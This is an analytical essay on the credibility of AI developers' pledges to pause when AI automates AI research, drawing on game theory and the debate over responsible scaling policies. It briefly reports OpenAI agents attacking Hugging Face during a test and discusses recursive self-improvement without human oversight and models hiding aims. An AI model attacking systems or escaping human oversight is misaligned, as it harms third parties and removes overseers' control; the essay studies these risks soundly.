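# The Credibility of AI Developers' Pledges to Pause at Automated AI Research

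## What developers have promised to do when AI automates AI research

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). All three have published a safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. For example, a company tests whether its models can help someone make a biological weapon, and promises to add protections once a model reaches a set level of ability. Anthropic (2023) began the practice with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and "RSP" is now also a general name for these frameworks. Some developers went further and made a pause pledge, a public promise to stop or delay some part of their AI work under a stated condition. No law required these pledges, and the developers can rewrite them.

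One such condition is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers, including work on their own successors. Researchers think up changes to a model or its training, write the code, run experiments on many computer chips, and use the results to decide what to try next. A model that can do part of this work helps build the next model, which may then do a larger part.

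Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models. In its full form, it would need no human direction. Writers in the field use the term for both the process and its end point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), applies it to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he writes is starting to happen across the industry. Three months earlier, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic had reserved the term for the point at which AI systems design and build their successors with little human input, and had said, "We are not there yet". A promise to stop "at recursive self-improvement" would therefore have come due in September 2026 under Amodei's definition but not under Anthropic's earlier one.

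### Why AI research has a threshold of its own

Most thresholds in safety frameworks concern harms that someone could do with the model, such as releasing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. Skill at AI research does no such harm directly, but developers set a research-automation threshold (the level of automated AI research at which they must adopt stronger measures or pause) because that skill affects how soon models gain the other dangerous capabilities.

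Suppose a company expects a model with dangerous biological skills in eighteen months and needs twelve months to build the safeguards, which leaves six months to spare. If AI doubles the pace of capability progress, the dangerous model arrives in nine months and the safeguards come three months late, unless AI speeds up the safety work by a similar amount. The same arithmetic applies to cyberattacks and to dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

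Anthropic now sets its threshold at a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities advance, compared with 2018 to 2024. In version 3.1 of its RSP, from April 2026, the company explained that this is different from a doubling of researchers' productivity. Productivity could double well before the rate of progress does, because an engineer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for the chips on which the experiments run. A year earlier, Anthropic had used two thresholds instead, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work and a higher one for AI that dramatically sped up the growth of its models.

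A company can also automate its research without releasing anything, so safeguards that apply only at release come too late. As people do less of the research, fewer of them know how a new model came to be the way it is. Amodei worries that automated research, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control these systems.

Some academics think these claims are exaggerated. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in June 2026 that Anthropic's evidence, mostly the share of code that AI writes, pointed to a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech wrote about a "hype train".

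The evidence has grown since then. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. Models have also been improving faster. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these data for the evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. It is disputed how much of this acceleration AI caused. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), attributed it in *gw's Shortform* to two years of delayed human research and unused computing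 power producing results at once. The dates fit that explanation, and a loss curve cannot show whether people or AI had the ideas, so the share of code that AI writes is more direct evidence that AI is doing part of the work.

### What a pause can stop

Companies and commentators use "pause" to mean stopping any of four activities: training a stronger model, releasing it, using it inside the company, or doing AI research at all. A company can stop one and continue the others.

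Most people picture a pause as a halt to training. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported one in August 2026, when OpenAI was slowing development over concerns about security and alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend). Even a halt to training is less simple than it sounds, because training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it then learns through rewards to solve problems and act as an assistant. A limit defined by pretraining loss, which measures the model's error in predicting text, restricts only the first stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came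 from reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that at a fixed pretraining loss, the capabilities of reasoning models with downloadable weights still rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models overall. If the leading closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, such a cap on pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

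Withholding a model from release is a much narrower step than pausing. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it was too good at finding flaws in software. This keeps a dangerous tool from outsiders but does little about automated AI research, since the developer can still use the model to work on its successor.

Stopping internal use (a company's own use of a model, including for research) directly prevents the model from automating the company's research, but it also deprives the company of its best research tool. A milder version is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which nobody at the company may use a new model to improve future ones.

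The broadest pause would cover AI research as a whole. The case for it came up in replies to Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, where the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that limiting only training runs lets a company keep accumulating better algorithms. The postponed progress can then arrive all at once when the limit ends or somebody steals the algorithms. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power. Lorica reports that Anthropic has a similar concern that developers could spend the time under a pretraining cap finding better ways to train.

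Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Headlines about AI leaders who want to slow down are therefore not evidence that they have promised to stop.

### What kind of promise it is

Promises also differ in the conditions under which they bind. An unconditional halt would bind immediately, or at the threshold, regardless of what safeguards existed or what rivals did. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, asked for something close to this, a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading developer adopted the proposal. Amodei still thinks it made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. By the same reasoning, a slowdown now would be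 quite valuable.

Safety frameworks introduced the pledge to halt until safeguards exist. The company stops at the threshold and resumes once its protections are good enough. Anthropic's 2023 policy worked this way, and so does the clause on AI research in OpenAI's framework. On paper this is a real constraint, though someone still has to judge what counts as "good enough."

Most of the 2026 proposals take a third form, in which a developer halts only if its rivals also stop. In June Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, through a global mechanism that would include the leading developers and let them show that they had slowed. In November Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached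 a concrete milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, records that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped the field could agree on these limits.

These offers do not yet bind anyone, and how to measure a common limit is unsettled. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which makes their loss per piece look lower, so Anthropic would reach a common limit sooner if the limit did not adjust for this. OpenAI staff answered that the adjustment would be easy and that they had not made a specific proposal. A developer would not fall behind its competitors by keeping a conditional promise, but a single refusal is enough to prevent the promise from ever taking effect. Giansiracusa put the chance of a slowdown at zero, naming Elon Musk, the head of the developer xAI, as someone who would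 never agree.

Statements of intent are the least demanding kind of pledge. Jared Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer on 4 December, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* says that one of the company's goals is to find ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. Neither statement sets a threshold or names an action that the company would take, so it would be hard to show that either company had broken its pledge.

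Amodei's essay is mainly of this kind, but one commitment took effect at once. Anthropic committed to giving outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing, employee-like access to the company regardless of what others do. They can check whether Anthropic keeps a promise, but their presence does not commit it to halt anything.

### How the promises came about

- September 2023: Anthropic puts version 1.0 of its RSP into effect, with a pledge to pause training if its safeguards fall behind its models.
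- December 2023: OpenAI publishes a trial version of its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. Days later, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agree to publish such frameworks and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The promise covers severe risks in general and does not single out AI research.
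- April 2025: OpenAI revises its framework and attaches a halt to the highest level of what it calls AI self-improvement.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its RSP as version 3.0 and withdraws its general pause pledge.
- August 2026: OpenAI pauses some work on a coming model, Astra, because it cannot rule out critical hacking abilities, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports. This follows an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.
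- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing. Leaders of other large AI companies add their voices within two days, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.
- 29 September 2026: Six AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. For Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the terms amounted to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

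The pledges have thus become more conditional while AI has come closer to automating AI research. The table gives the three developers' positions and the dates of the framework versions they come from.

| Developer | Framework version | Research-automation threshold | Promise to halt at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSP 3.3, May 2026 | AI doubles the pace of capability progress | No general promise since February 2026; the company says it remains free to pause |
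| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | AI can fully automate AI research, or speeds up progress about fivefold for several months | Yes: halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3, September 2025 | AI substantially speeds up AI development, or fully automates it | No explicit promise; a safety review comes before release and before large-scale internal use |

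By contrast, Meta's February 2025 framework set no threshold for AI research. In it, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, but only if the risk involved cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons.

Of the group, OpenAI has made the plainest promise to halt, but the wording may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was redrafting the framework. OpenAI has since used its top rating, Critical, for the first time. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) gave Astra that rating for its hacking abilities, not for AI research, and set out the stronger safeguards under which the company would release the model.

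## What makes a promise credible rather than cheap talk

OpenAI's promise to halt consists of words, as do the weaker pledges from other developers. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what other people choose, calls words with nothing else attached "cheap talk". *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". Costless means that sending the message does not in itself make the speaker better or worse off, nonbinding means that the speaker stays free to do something else afterwards, and nonverifiable means that the listener cannot check the message.

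Cheap talk can be true and worth listening to, although people often use the term as an insult for a promise they take to be a lie. Farrell and Rabin give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer wants to put able people in a demanding job and everyone else in an easier one. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job only when her ability is high, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can take her word. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. Her claim is cheap talk in both cases, but the employer can learn from it only when her interests match the employer's.

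A company's interests often partly match those of outsiders. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can then still convey information, though only vaguely, and that it conveys more when the two sides' preferences are closer. Suppose a company's caution has a true score from 0 to 100, and outsiders think every score equally likely. The company would like to seem 10 points more cautious than it is, but no more, because investors avoid companies that look timid. Outsiders cannot trust an exact score, since the company would add 10 to it, and if they subtracted 10 to correct for this, the company would add 20.

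Outsiders can still learn whether the company's caution score is above or below 30. If the company says "below 30", they assume 15, and if it says "above 30", they assume 65, the middle of each range. A company with a true score of 25 wants them to believe 35. Telling the truth leaves their estimate 20 points lower than the company wants, while lying would leave it 30 points higher, so the company tells the truth. If it wanted to seem 25 or more points more cautious than it was, outsiders could learn nothing from any message it sent.

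A developer that tells regulators it would pause gains if they believe it, whether or not it would actually pause. The text of a pledge is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Talk may have more effect between rival developers. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement about the speaker's own plans. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the listener's belief would give the speaker a reason to carry it out. For example, "I'm going to the Italian restaurant" passes both tests when said to a friend the speaker hopes to meet there.

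A developer's promise to pause if others do may be self-committing, meaning that the developer would want to keep it if the others believed it. But the developer might also want them to believe it if it secretly planned to continue. Farrell and Rabin discuss a similar problem with two hunters, who get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. The statement "I will hunt the stag" is self-committing, because a hunter whose partner believes it and comes along gets 9 by hunting the stag and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits also wants the partner to hunt the stag, since the hunter then gets 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the statement is worthless, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help a good deal in practice.

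Developers who would rather pause together than race on alone are in the same position as the hunters, and talking about common limits could help them. If each would rather race on while the others paused, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each then does better by racing whatever the others do, so a promise to pause fails both tests.

### Signals that cost something

When talk is uninformative, a listener can look for an action that only a sincere speaker would find worth taking. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works this out for education. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, so they get no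 education. The more productive workers spend only 0.75 to earn the same raise, so they get 1.5 units. The employer can then tell the two groups apart by their education, even though in the example it makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

Spending money on safety does little by itself to show that a company will keep its pledge. A safety team or a secure data centre costs about as much for a company that plans to break its pledge as for one that plans to keep it, and both companies get the good publicity. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes a stronger version of this point in examining how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government that intended to exploit its advantage would gain even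 more from looking restrained than one that did not, so it would be willing to pay to look that way. How far this applies to a company depends on how much it expects to gain by continuing past the threshold at which it pledged to pause.

The timing of the cost also matters. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes sinking costs, which means incurring them now, from tying hands, which means arranging to incur them later if one breaks one's word. Tying hands fits Spence's requirement much better, because only a company that breaks its promise bears the penalty.

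CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied these ideas to AI and counts public commitments to test AI models as a way of tying hands. A public pause pledge could also tie a company's hands, but it is cheap talk if nobody would punish the company for breaking it.

### Giving up the way out

The economist Thomas Schelling studied people who go further and deliberately give up their freedom to choose. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows he would pay more, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. The seller can see this and must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

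The commitment can fail if the seller pays the third person to call off the bet. A commitment holds only as long as whoever can cancel it refuses to, and in a voluntary pledge that is usually the company that made it.

Companies can bind themselves. Schelling points out that a corporation's "right" to be sued gives it the power to make promises, since people will lend to it or sign contracts with it only if they can take it to court. A developer could sign a contract that required it to pay heavy damages if it trained past a threshold. It could also give an outside body control of its computer chips, so that it needed that body's permission to use them. Patell and Guest call the extreme case a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the forbidden step difficult or impossible later.

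All these devices are meant to make a commitment credible, which here means that the promiser will still have sufficient reason to keep it when the time comes. Patell and Guest instead define the term by what the other side believes. Commitments that are credible in one sense are usually credible in the other, but outsiders can believe a promise that the company will have good reason to break.

### When a company keeps its pledge

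*A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) studies agreements that no outside party enforces. A party abandons such an agreement if and only if its immediate gain from leaving exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by staying.

A pause pledge is similar, except that the company may also want to pause for its own reasons. Three quantities matter once the threshold arrives:

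- G is the company's private gain from continuing its AI work.
- H is the value the company puts on the risk that its own pause avoids.
- P is the penalty for breaking the pledge, which covers everything the company would lose by doing so, such as trust, staff or money.

A company that continues gains G but bears H and P, so it ends up with G − H − P. Compared with that, a company that pauses gets zero. It therefore keeps its pledge when

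H + P ≥ G.

Suppose G = 10, H = 6 and P = 8, in any unit. H + P is 14, which is more than 10, so the pledge holds. Without the pledge there would be no penalty, and the company would continue because 6 is less than 10. Any penalty of 4 or more would be enough to change its decision.

If H were 12, the company would pause even without a promise. A company can therefore keep a pledge that is pure cheap talk, for which P is zero, but only when it would have paused anyway. Such a pledge can at most reveal what the company already prefers.

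H is easy to overestimate. It covers only the risk that the company's own pause removes, so a company can be very frightened of AI and still have a small H. Suppose it rates the whole danger at 60 but thinks that rivals would create nine-tenths of it regardless. Its own pause then avoids only 6. If the rivals stopped too, its pause might remove most of the remaining danger, and H could exceed G even with no penalty. But being the only developer still working might also raise G. Whether developers are in the hunters' position or a prisoner's dilemma depends on which of the two grows more.

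Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and a company's board, founders and investors may each assign a different value to H. All three quantities can also change between when the company makes the promise and when it reaches the threshold. The condition is still useful for judging whether a feature makes a pledge easier or harder to break.

### Five questions to put to a pledge

1. Can outsiders see whether the trigger was met? They also need to see whether the company then stopped. A company pays no penalty for a breach that nobody discovers, so P is really the loss multiplied by the chance of discovery. If discovery would cost 8 and the chance is one in two, P is 4 and the pledge in the example only just holds. At one in four it fails. Schelling describes a plan of this kind from 1950, when the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with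 sound policies and less to others. It had not settled the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had gained or lost, and the plan was hard to believe. A research-automation threshold that only the company can measure has the same defect.

2. Who decides? A company that judges its own case can continue without openly breaking its word, by finding that its model falls just short of the threshold. Schelling warned that a threat loses credibility if its limits are vague, because the person who made it will look for a way out once carrying it out has become unpleasant. Pausing is unpleasant for a company in much the same way. An outside judge helps, provided the company cannot simply replace a judge whose answer it dislikes.

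3. What does breaking it cost? The penalty has to be at least G − H, and outsiders can only guess at both. A good name is no guarantee. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, note that even firms known for honouring their contracts may make more money by breaking them.

4. Can the promiser rewrite it alone? If so, the company can amend the promise before the threshold arrives, and what matters is the cheaper of the two ways out. Suppose that an open breach would cost 8 but a rewrite only 3. Then H + P is 9, and the company rewrites. A rewrite will probably cost less than a breach because the company can give reasons for it, some of them good. Schelling observed that people who back down need an excuse, preferably a new interpretation of what they had originally promised. A company that can rewrite cheaply can escape however visible the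 trigger is and however heavy the penalty for an open breach. A rule that an outside body must agree to any change would close off this route.

5. Has it already paid something to make the promise? Money already spent is gone whether the company pauses or not, so it does not affect the later choice. As Spence's example shows, it is evidence of good intentions only if an insincere company would have found it more expensive. It is different if the company gets the money back only by keeping its word. Patell and Guest suggest that a government could place assets in escrow, to be forfeited if it broke its commitment. If the company that could rewrite its pledge for 3 had also put 2 in escrow, and would lose it by rewriting, H + P would be 11 and the pledge would hold.

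### Sincere promises and credible ones

A company's promise is sincere if the company intends to keep it at the time it makes it. Whether the promise is credible depends on the reasons the company will later have to keep or break it, so a sincere promise may not be credible.

The founders of Company A are afraid of automated AI research and intend to stop at the threshold. They publish a pledge, leave the judgement to their own staff and keep the right to amend the text. When the company reaches the threshold, continuing turns out to be worth 10, about twice what they had expected. H is 6, and P is only 1 because they can easily amend the pledge. The total of 7 is less than 10, so the company continues, even though the founders were sincere when they made the pledge.

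Company B's chief executive thinks the danger is exaggerated, so H is 2. The executive makes a pledge only to win a large government contract and intends to ignore it. But the contract lets government inspectors measure the company's models and decide whether it has reached the threshold, and the company cannot change the terms alone. If it continues, it loses business worth 9. Added to H, that makes 11, which exceeds the same gain of 10, so the company pauses.

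Sincerity still adds some credibility. Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less than game theory predicts. They cite a 1995 bargaining experiment in which people who could talk freely did better than the theoretical limit for purely self-interested players, and they take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Leaders who would hate to break their word add to P without any outsider having to impose a penalty, but this part of P can disappear when they leave. Patell and Guest make the same point about governments, whose aims change as officials come and go or change their minds.

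A company's willingness to accept a heavy penalty for breaking its pledge is evidence of sincerity, because it gives up little if it expects to keep the pledge and a lot if it expects to break it. Refusing any penalty therefore suggests insincerity, though not conclusively. A sincere company may worry that it has set the threshold wrongly, or that a more reckless rival will take the lead while it pauses, and Schelling acknowledged that people who bind themselves can get stuck in a position that suits nobody. But a company with these worries could still accept the penalty and let an outside body decide when to make an exception.

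## The defence that responsible scaling policies are pauses done right

Anthropic's first RSP set no penalty for breaking it and let the company's own board amend it. Several researchers who thought AI could be catastrophic supported it anyway. They expected companies to accept a conditional pause long before an immediate one, and they hoped that governments would then make such pauses compulsory.

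Evan Hubinger argued in October 2023 that RSPs are "pauses done right". He disclosed that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped to draft its RSP. In his view, anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, but campaigners rarely named one. Under an RSP, the company stops training stronger models when tests find a specified dangerous ability, and resumes once it has met specified targets for safety and security.

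Hubinger relied on tests of what a model could do if it tried, such as copying itself onto other computers, which he thought developers could already run well. Nobody could yet test whether a model powerful enough to take control from people would try to. He therefore wanted RSPs to leave an explicit gap at that level, for researchers to fill once they understood models' inner workings well enough to rule out hidden aims. Until then, companies would have to stop scaling and put their resources into that research.

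The rest of his argument was political. The strictest conditions apply only to future models, and companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than present ones. People who doubt that AI will ever become dangerous can sign too, since they expect the conditions never to apply. Once most developers had signed, governments could make the commitments mandatory for the rest. Hubinger thought governments were very good at dealing with an industry in which 80 per cent of companies had committed to safety standards and 20 per cent were going ahead without them.

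### Supporters who also wanted regulation

The general idea of an RSP came from the evaluator METR and Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) presented the policies as a first step that cautious companies could take themselves, and predicted that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately. Regulation would halt training as well as work on better algorithms and the most advanced chips, possibly for decades. He supported RSPs as a compromise with people who saw less danger. He argued that a campaign for an immediate pause might produce only a ban on large training runs, and the postponed progress could then arrive all at once. With RSPs, people who disagreed about the danger could agree that some conditions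 would justify a pause, and they could tighten those conditions later. Karnofsky thought regulation would still be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, estimated that a very good RSP could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, but later explained that this figure assumed international regulation. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he doubted that every developer would adopt a voluntary policy or that anyone would oversee it adequately. He praised the concrete tests in Anthropic's RSP but wanted independent oversight of changes to it. He also thought critics could reasonably object to calling private companies "responsible"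 if they still caused a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

For both men, then, the value of an RSP depended heavily on what governments did next.

### When a pause starts and ends

Some readers of Hubinger's post rejected his complaint that pause campaigners were vague. The request in the Future of Life Institute's letter, a halt of at least six months, was easy to understand. One reader wrote that companies should simply stop building bigger AIs and leave the details of restarting for later. Hubinger replied by asking how much longer than six months the pause would last and what would end it.

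Another reader answered that work should resume when scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build advanced AI without a large risk of extinction. Nobody could yet turn that into a test, so a sensible pause had to stay vague. Hubinger partly concedes this by leaving a gap in his own proposal for the most dangerous models. His policy and the letter differ mainly in what companies do while that gap remains. The letter would have them stop, while an RSP lets them continue until a test finds danger, so an RSP relies heavily on the tests finding it in time.

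Hubinger had written that developers could test capabilities "reliably and robustly". A critic objected that people keep discovering new ways to get more out of a model, and that a model can do more when connected to tools. Hubinger admitted he had probably overstated this, but he thought the problem was manageable. He argued that tricks such as getting a model to write out its reasoning added little on most tasks compared with making the model larger.

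That reply is much less convincing now, given the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Much of that gap came from extra training, not just from better use of the model, so it goes beyond what the two were arguing about. Still, it suggests that a reassuring test result can go out of date quickly.

### Strong claims and weak text

One of the sharpest replies to Hubinger accused supporters of RSPs of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim was that companies had committed to pause before things became dangerous, and the modest one was that they had published a useful first draft. The critic feared that policymakers would remember only the bold claim.

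The critic wanted a company to name its tests, the scores at which it would stop and the safeguards that would let it resume, with evidence that the safeguards would work. Anthropic's RSP was much less specific. It ranked models by AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 covered models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic had not yet written the criteria for the next level, ASL-4, and had promised only to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

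Hubinger agreed that an RSP could look adequate to governments when it wasn't, and said he was writing partly to bring public pressure on companies to improve theirs. But he thought writing the hardest tests too early would make them easy to game. Another defender argued that nobody knew how to write much better commitments. That is a fair excuse for an unfinished policy, but it also supports the critic's view that companies should have advertised the policy more cautiously.

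Anthropic later filled part of the gap. Hubinger pointed out that the company had specified its ASL-4 thresholds and tested Claude Opus 4 against them before releasing the model in 2025. But Anthropic had still given little detail about the safeguards it would need at that level, so the policy had a trigger for its most important pause but no clear condition for resuming.

Events in 2026 made the charge harder to dismiss. When Anthropic withdrew its general pause pledge that February, Karnofsky (2026), who had joined the company and led the rewriting, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs. He acknowledged that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and he held the company responsible for that. In a LessWrong reply, a critic recalled that Anthropic employees had almost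 always described the RSP as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The critic made an exception for Karnofsky, whose account had seemed consistent over the years, though another reader disputed even that. These are one person's memories of private conversations, but Karnofsky's admission lends them some support.

### Risk management without numbers

*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Simeon Campos, writing as simeon_c, 2023) compared RSPs with how other dangerous industries manage risk. Those industries usually first decide how much risk is acceptable, then list everything that could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each item is, and add protections until the total risk falls below the limit. The American nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs in which core damage should happen no more than once in 10,000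 years.

Anthropic's RSP specified which protections to add when a model showed a certain ability, but it gave no figure for the remaining chance of catastrophe, so nobody could tell from it whether that chance was one in a hundred or one in a million. The company also had no systematic way of looking for dangers that its tests did not cover. Campos proposed renaming responsible scaling policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and having each company say which regulations would be sufficient.

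Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause". METR had suggested that a developer could keep scaling if its rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. The clause exists for a good reason, since without it the careful companies might stop while the careless ones carried on. But any company in a race can regard itself as the careful one, so a pledge with this clause is much closer to a promise to pause if rivals do.

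An obvious objection to Campos is that nobody can estimate these probabilities for AI, and Anthropic's later experience supports it. According to Karnofsky, the company became unable to show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low, but nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Campos had anticipated this objection. He noted that nuclear engineers also had little data when they began estimating the chance of rare accidents in the 1970s, and he argued that a developer that cannot show its risk is acceptable has already failed. The two sides disagree less about how uncertain the risk is than about whether a company should be allowed to continue while it remains uncertain.

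### The objection that companies always pass

In 2023 a critic doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under its RSP, because the security conditions for ASL-3 were a list of measures that the company could carry out whenever it liked. The critic expected it to complete the list and carry on. Amodei had described the policy in similar terms on a podcast that October, saying that it slowed the company down only where absolutely necessary.

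Defenders answered that a company would have to pause if it developed a dangerous model before finishing its list of safeguards. A company that finished early would not have to pause at all, which they saw as an advantage because it gave companies a reason to start work on safeguards as soon as possible. Traders on a prediction market at one point gave Anthropic a 35 per cent chance of pausing for at least a month over security.

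In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as it released Claude Opus 4, without announcing a pause. The critic had been right about the outcome. But its RSP could still have been useful if it made the company do work it would otherwise have skipped, and Karnofsky thinks it did.

The clearest success was preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Anthropic's researchers built classifiers, separate AI filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and prioritised this work largely because of the RSP. Much of the difficulty was organisational. Engineers had to run the filters cheaply on every relevant product, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and companies that sold access to Claude had to apply the same rules. An official responsible for the RSP coordinated this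 work across departments. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very like the policy, although he is unsure the result justified all the effort.

Security went less well. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights, the very large files of numbers that make up the model. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it took attention from more ordinary security work. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant protecting the weights even from technically skilled employees with authorised access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without the limits on outgoing data. Outsiders learn little from a company's announcement that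 it has met a standard when its own staff interpret that standard so differently.

Karnofsky worked on the policy he describes, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. But he is frank about the failures, which makes his account of the success more believable.

Karnofsky says that the higher thresholds, including the one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, seemed to require protection against government-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought that models could well cross them within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's products so severely that the effect would be similar. The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements did not apply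 soon. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause. Anthropic itself gave this as a reason for rewriting the policy.

The same policy could work at one level and fail at the next. Suppose, for example, that continuing is worth 10 to a company, that it values the risk its own pause would avoid at 2, and that it would lose 3 by rewriting its policy. If safeguards that remove the risk cost 2, the company builds them, because that leaves it with 8, compared with 5 from rewriting the policy and 0 from pausing. If the safeguards cost 12, building them would leave it with −2, so it rewrites the policy. The ASL-3 record is therefore good evidence that an RSP can make a company do affordable safety work, but weak evidence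 that the company would stop when no affordable safeguard exists.

### From company policy to law

Hubinger was right that companies would accept RSPs more readily than an immediate pause. When he wrote, only Anthropic had one. Seven months later, sixteen companies had agreed to publish similar frameworks, while no leading developer had accepted the six-month halt. The companies may have agreed partly because they expected the policies to be only a small burden.

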